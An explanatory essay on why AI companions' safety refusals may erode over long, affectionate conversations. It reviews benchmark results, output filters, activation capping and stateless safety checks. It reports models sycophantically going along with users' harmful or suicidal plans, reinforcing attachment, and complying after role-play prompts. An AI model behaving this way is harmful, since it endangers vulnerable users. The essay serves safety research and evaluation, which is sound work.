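A pessimist about ordinary safety training doesn't have to settle whether agreement, persona drift or consistency does the damage. The argument can rest on how developers train their models:

1. Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests mostly with single messages and short conversations.
2. After months of an affirming history, a companion's prompt looks very different from those examples.
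3. Training secures a model's behaviour only on prompts that resemble the training examples.

Conclusion: nothing secures a companion's refusals after a long, affirming history.

This doesn't mean that safety training cannot survive a long, affirming history. A model may keep refusing to endorse harmful plans in conversations unlike any in its training, though the pessimist would call that luck. A company that sells a companion to suicidal teenagers shouldn't rely on luck, so the conclusion is still serious.

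Companies usually do safety training on short examples, but they can change this practice. In most apps, a long history looks different from those examples, though less so when the prompt holds only a short excerpt of it.

How far training carries over to unfamiliar prompts depends on the method, so the claim that it works only on familiar ones is the weakest premise. Instruction fine-tuning works best when the text so far is close to an example the model has seen, but Lambert writes that preference training generalises far better across domains. This doesn't establish whether a refusal learned on one message will hold after five thousand, which still has to be measured.

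### How much models differ under the same pressure

Some models fail far more often than others under similar pressure, so a persistent user can't simply override every model's training. Liao and colleagues tested ten models in CompanionEval, where simulated users push companions towards harmful behaviour. GPT-5.6 Luna failed in 5.39% of seven-turn conversations and Qwen3-32B in 57.91%.

Part of that gap is already there on the first turn, so it might show only how well each model refuses at the start, and not how well its refusals last. The separate runs at one, three, five and seven turns give a rough per-turn failure rate for each model:

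| Model | Turn 1 | Turns 2–3 | Turns 4–5 | Turns 6–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 11.6% | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 12.1% | 9.5% | 7.0% |

Each of the other two models fails at least eight times as often as Luna at every stage. Luna's advantage may be larger than the later columns show, because the weaker models' most fragile conversations have already failed and are no longer counted.

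The pattern of Luna's failures points to training, though Luna is also newer than GPT-4o mini, and a more capable model may be better at noticing where a conversation is heading. Luna almost never failed in several general categories of harm, but it failed in 27% of the infidelity conversations, averaged over the four lengths. Each category has the same number of settings, so infidelity accounts for more than half of Luna's failures. Recognising infidelity surely takes no more intelligence than recognising a suicide plan, so it is more likely that OpenAI trained the model thoroughly on dangerous content and hardly at all on how a girlfriend character should talk about other men.

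A seven-turn test can't show what happens over months. Luna's failure rate of 0.2% per turn for the last two turns comes from a difference of 0.30 percentage points between two sets of about 1,280 conversations, with a margin of error of roughly 1.7 points. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1% per turn. At 1%, about 63% of the remaining conversations would fail if the same pressure continued for another 100 turns. Even if nothing about the model or the user changed after turn 7, the test could not distinguish a companion that is safe for months from one that usually fails within a day.

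### Training and testing on long conversations

The most direct remedy is to train models on the conversations where they fail. In October 2025, two months after admitting that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, OpenAI described an updated GPT-5 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company had built a new test from long conversations based on real situations, choosing ones in which a model was likely to fail. It estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable.

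That is encouraging, but the accompanying chart, like OpenAI's earlier tests, doesn't show whether the model would approve of a plan. It covers conversations in which users ask for self-harm instructions, and OpenAI doesn't say how long those conversations were.

OpenAI also tested the same update for emotional reliance, meaning signs that a user is becoming attached to the model at the expense of other people. According to OpenAI, the August version of GPT-5 met the company's standard in 50.7% of these tests. The October version, released seven weeks later after training on such cases, met it in 97.6%. However, OpenAI wrote both the standard and the test, and clinicians who rated replies found a smaller improvement, with 42% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o gave. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of sensitive replies.

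Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the most informative set of results in December 2025. It compared three kinds of test on suicide and self-harm:

| Share of appropriate responses | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversations of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing a real past conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

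In the last of these tests, the company had a newer model take over partway through conversations that users had shared with a feedback button. The earlier replies came from older Claude models, which had sometimes handled the user badly. The new model reads those replies as its own, so a tendency to stay consistent would make it more likely to repeat their mistakes.

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 score almost identically on single messages but 55 points apart on inherited conversations. Opus 4.1 illustrates the pessimist's argument well, since its near-perfect score on short exchanges barely predicted its performance on long ones. Opus 4.5 usually recovered from a bad history, which is evidence against the stronger claim that refusals can't survive one.

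The test falls short of a history-swap test because Anthropic didn't send the same final messages without the history. The three rows use different conversations, so the drop from 97.2% to 36% may partly reflect harder situations. "Appropriate" also covers more than refusing to endorse a plan, since a reply could lose marks for being overbearing. Anthropic ran the tests without a system prompt, so the model wasn't playing the role of a user's husband.

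A similar test of sycophancy gave much worse results. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of older conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5%, and the small model Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had not specifically selected conversations with bad earlier replies, so some may have had little to correct. It attributes the differences partly to a trade-off. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which users can find excessive, and had reduced that tendency in Opus.

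Together, the results suggest that a model could refuse to approve a user's suicide and still go along with the beliefs behind it. For example, it could tell a man not to die for the planet while agreeing that only his death can save it.

Improvements can also reverse. In June 2026 Anthropic reported some regressions in how its new model, released as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm. The company dealt with most of them by changing the system prompt on its own website and said it was working on the training. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, published an analysis criticising Anthropic for reporting the decline quietly under a reassuring headline and pointing to comparable regressions reported in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. In September, Anthropic found that the next version, Mythos 5.1, did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations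 of several turns but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent models.

A fix in the system prompt is quick to make, but it protects only people who use the model through that prompt. A companion app built on the same model uses its own instructions, and the conversation history it adds can weaken their effect.

Outside testing has found that safety training holds up somewhat in ordinary use. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that reviews technology for families, reported that Claude held firm in a crisis when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject.

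### A filter outside the relationship

A separate filter can check a companion's replies without playing the user's lover, so it has no character or earlier promises to stay consistent with. Liao and colleagues built one, CompanionGuard, from failures exposed by their own test. They found the first harmful reply in each failed conversation and made two training examples from that conversation. One ended with the previous reply and was labeled "safe". The other included the harmful reply and was labeled "unsafe", with one of 13 categories of harm. They intended these examples to teach the filter to detect when a conversation first becomes harmful.

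This works only if the judge correctly identified when each failure happened. Otherwise, the "safe" example may already contain a harmful reply. The pairing also added little. CompanionGuard scored 68.31 on the researchers' main measure, against 67.33 for a version trained on whole conversations.

That measure is macro-F1. For a single category, precision is the share of the filter's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it catches. F1 combines them:

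F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low, so a filter can't do well by flagging everything or almost nothing. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all 14 classes, the 13 harms and "safe", so a rare harm counts as much as a common one. CompanionGuard scored 68.31 out of 100, compared with 57.21 for the best general model, Claude Sonnet 5, and 37.36 for the best existing filter.

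Macro-F1 is a poor guide to whether a filter would have stopped a bad reply, however. It penalises a filter that correctly flags a reply but puts it in the wrong category, and a user in danger doesn't care about the category. The published accuracy and the F1 score for "unsafe" are more useful, because together they determine how many mistakes of each kind a filter made. If W is the number of wrong answers and C the number of harmful replies caught, then

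F1 = 2C / (2C + W)

CompanionGuard gave the wrong answer on 227 of 857 test examples and had an F1 of 77.46%, so C is 390. The test contained 528 harmful examples, which means that it missed 138. The other 89 mistakes were false alarms. The same calculation works for the other filters:

| Filter | Harmful examples missed | Safe examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CompanionGuard | 26% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna as a judge | 6% | 73% |
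| gpt-oss-safeguard, given the same categories | 54% | 19% |
| CompanionGuard on real companion chats | 68% | 8% |

Flagging every example in the test would have scored an F1 of about 76%, barely below CompanionGuard's. The safe examples were unusually difficult because many stop one reply before a failure, so the false alarm rate in everyday chat should be lower.

It was lower on the 1,391 real chats in CompanionHarm, a separate collection, but the filter also missed about two thirds of the harm in them. CompanionGuard's macro-F1 fell to 19.11 on that collection. It scored 41.52 on a collection of real Replika conversations with fewer categories. Simulated users evidently don't write much like real ones.

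If 1 in 100 conversations on an app contained a harmful reply, and CompanionGuard performed as it did on CompanionHarm, then in 10,000 conversations it would catch about 32 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 826 harmless ones. An app that interrupted every flagged conversation would interrupt about 26 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

CompanionGuard also reads the earlier dialogue, so a misleading history could still distort its judgements. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors from Microsoft that avoid this by basing each judgement on the latest reply. They don't look for harmful plans, but for eight risky behaviours, including promises to support whatever the user decides and attachment reinforcement, in which the model presents the user's company as something it needs. A lightweight classifier screens every reply, and a language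 model examines only the suspicious ones. The average F1 on held-out examples was 0.79.

Such a detector could give an early warning. If a companion tells a user in March that it will back any decision she makes, it makes a conversation in April more dangerous, even though it hasn't mentioned death. But the researchers left requests for role-play out of their data, so the detectors' scores are weak evidence of how they would perform in an app where everyone is in character. A filter that relies on the latest reply can't recognise "please do" as an invitation to die, because that meaning comes from earlier messages.

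### Holding the model near its assistant character

Activation capping intervenes while the model is writing a reply, whereas filters act afterward. Lu and colleagues developed the method in *The Assistant Axis*, using a direction they had found inside three models that separates the assistant from other characters. The method sets a minimum along this direction and pushes the model's activations back up whenever they fall below it.

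As before, h is the list of activations, v is the axis, and h · v is the model's position on it. If τ is the floor, the rule is

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

If the position is above the floor, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the rule adds just enough of v to raise it to the floor. For example, with a floor of 5 and an axis of length 1, a position of 7 stays at 7. A position of 2 gives a minimum of −3, so the rule adds three units of v and the position becomes 5. The rest of the activations, which carry the content of the reply, do not change.

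The researchers applied this at every token, in 8 of the 64 layers (successive stages of computation) in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They set the floor at the 25th percentile of the positions they recorded across all characters, close to the assistant's usual position.

They then tried prompts that tell a model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Since such prompts usually worked on an uncapped model, a cut of that size would still leave roughly 26% to 35% of answers harmful, which is far from safe.

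In another simulated conversation, a lonely user withdrew from everyone else. Qwen promised to be with them forever and missed a possible allusion to suicide. In the capped replay, Qwen stayed supportive but gently suggested contact with other people.

Capping suits an assistant better than a companion, because a companion's character is supposed to differ from the assistant's. A floor at the assistant's usual position might leave the user with a polite helper that keeps only the companion's name. But the character may survive. When capped, Qwen still played a criminal information broker, but it refused unethical requests or offered legal alternatives. That test did not involve users who were in love with the character.

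The method also requires access to the model's internal activations. A company that runs its own model could use it, but an app that rents a model from another company usually can't. The method can only help where drift causes the harm, so it would not have helped with Eliza, which ran on a text-continuation model and had no assistant character to return to.

### A second look without the affection

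If the history is the problem, an app could send any message that might be a plan to a separate copy of the model, without the companion's character or the earlier conversation, and ask how a careful person should respond. The companion would then have to follow that judgement.

Checking a message without the conversation history is attractive when the user states a plan plainly, because models do best on single messages. The danger in "I believe my purpose is to assassinate the Queen" is clear without context. Anthropic's models responded appropriately to over 97% of single messages with a clear risk, and the check would require one extra reply.

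Deleting the history could make a coded plan harder to recognize. Deleting Sewell's ten months of romance would also delete his statements that he thought about killing himself, leaving the separate copy with no reason to object to his coming home. Adam's message about the first day of school has the same problem.

The check needs the earlier signs of danger without the romantic conversation around them. In 2026, OpenAI built something close to this, which it calls safety summaries. A model trained for the purpose writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT receives these notes only when they are relevant to a serious risk, including in a later conversation. Unlike ChatGPT's ordinary memories, they are not meant to personalise its replies.

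In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, the new training and notes increased safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, the increases were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% increase could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

The notes can also be wrong. Evaluators rated their factual accuracy 4.34 out of 5, which is good for a summary but uncomfortably low for a record that someone is suicidal. If a note mistook a novelist's work on a death scene for a sign of risk, ChatGPT could be oddly careful with her the next day. OpenAI limits the harm from such mistakes by keeping the notes only for a time, but an accurate warning may then expire while it is still needed. Sewell told a therapist character about suicide in September and died in February, so a note kept for three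 months would have expired before his death.

### What a refusal can cost

A refusal that ends the conversation may be the worst kind for someone who has confided in nobody else. Chail had lied to nearly everyone except Sarai, and Adam wrote that only ChatGPT knew about his suicide attempts. If their companions had answered with a fixed message and gone silent, each would have lost his only confidant at the most dangerous moment. Anthropic lets Claude end some abusive conversations, but tells it not to when a user might be about to harm themselves or someone else.

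Even a good refusal may not reach the user. Sewell told the therapist character that it didn't understand, and he kept talking to Daenerys.

False alarms are also a problem, because people write about death for many innocent reasons. Anthropic's classifier flags fictional scenarios centred on suicide, but the user then sees a banner with sources of help, and the story is left alone. That is a sensible response to a weak signal but would be a poor one to a strong signal, because a banner does nothing about a reply that invites the user to die.

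Akpinar and colleagues warn that suppressing content outright can hide how many false alarms a system produces and drive users to less restrictive platforms. This could be a serious problem for companions, because someone who leaves a careful app that keeps interrupting his war story may end up on one whose model was never trained to refuse anything.

Restricting companions might also remove something that keeps people alive. The most often cited evidence is *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024), which surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. About 30 of them (3%) credited Replika with halting their suicidal thoughts.

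These reports should be taken seriously, but they can't show what would have happened without the app. The survey had no comparison group, and suicidal thoughts often pass without any chatbot. It also sampled current users, and people whom Replika had made worse would be more likely to have deleted it, while anyone who had died could not answer. The 3% therefore doesn't measure how often companions prevent suicide, and it can't be meaningfully compared with the number of known deaths.

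Other research is less favourable. Laestadius and colleagues, in *Too human and not human enough* (2024), analysed 582 Reddit posts about Replika and mental health and found harm from emotional dependence, with some users feeling responsible for the chatbot's needs. Akpinar and colleagues reviewed more recent studies, including a randomised trial of extended chatbot use, and concluded that bad outcomes depend heavily on the user's circumstances. A companion probably makes some lonely people safer and puts others in more danger. Either way, the students' accounts are a reason to want companions that object well, since nobody in the survey's 3% needed a chatbot that would have approved of their death.

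### A companion that objects in character

Suppose a woman's AI companion plays a ship's captain, and she writes that she will sail to him at midnight and never come back. A good reply might be: "I love you, and I don't want you to come aboard tonight. If sailing means dying, my answer is no. Are you thinking of killing yourself? Can someone come and sit with you, or will you call a crisis line while we talk?"

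The captain is still affectionate and recognisably himself, but he asks about suicide in plain words, so they are no longer discussing the plan in code. If she really was writing a sea story, she can say so, and she has only had to answer one question. Otherwise, he has objected to the plan without leaving her and has pointed her to people who can help in ways he can't.

Some evidence suggests that an objection from a companion can matter more than one from a stranger. The judge accepted that Chail gave up because he remembered his companion Sarai's reply that his purpose was to live. In one exchange, Sewell told his companion that he wouldn't go through with it, "Just for you, Dany."

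That last example also shows a danger, because Daenerys objected by describing what his death would do to her. A detector for attachment reinforcement should probably flag such replies. If a boy stays alive for a character's sake, the character can also take away that reason to live, and when she asked him to come home, his attachment to her became a reason to die. The captain would do better to tell the user that her life matters and that other people can help than to say he couldn't bear to lose her. Similarly, in OpenAI's sample reply to a user who prefers AI to people, the chatbot says it is glad of the company but is there to add to what people give, "not replace them".

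Preference training seems well suited to teaching a companion to reply like this reliably. A developer could take long affectionate histories, end each with a plan, and train the model to prefer a warm objection over either agreement or a cold recital of a hotline number. Some histories should end with a coded plan and others with the same words meant innocently, so that the model learns to use the context rather than react to the word "home" alone. OpenAI reports that training GPT-5 to give the safe part of an answer, instead of flatly refusing, improved both safety and helpfulness.

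It is harder to tell whether such training would work in situations the developer hadn't thought of. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence that it could. The researchers trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written by someone with a particular belief about themselves, such as being lovable or incapable. They then gave the models a questionnaire about other things, such as how they would cope with a problem or explain an event. The models chose the answer that fitted the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, compared with 16.7% before training.

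The belief also persisted when the researchers gave the model a different role. A description in the prompt had a shallower effect, which largely vanished once the researchers accounted for answers that merely resembled the description's wording. A companion trained to want the user alive may therefore object in more situations than one given that wish in its character description.

However, the effect may not extend from lateness to suicide. The trained beliefs were about the self, and Wu and colleagues did not test whether a model would oppose a user's plan, let alone after months of affection. The shift was also modest, and a companion that objected to harmful plans only 41% of the time would be unsafe. This kind of training can also have side effects. On factual questions they could answer correctly, models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable answered "I don't know"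 three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief.

The researchers also found that mixing in reactions that came from a second belief weakened the effect of the first. This is relevant to current companion apps, because an app that rewards its companion for agreeing with users in everyday conversation, and adds a few hundred examples in which it objects to suicide, may be mixing two characters in the same way. A companion that reliably opposed suicide would probably also have to disagree with users about everyday matters, for example by telling a user who is upset with his sister that she forgot his birthday because she was busy.
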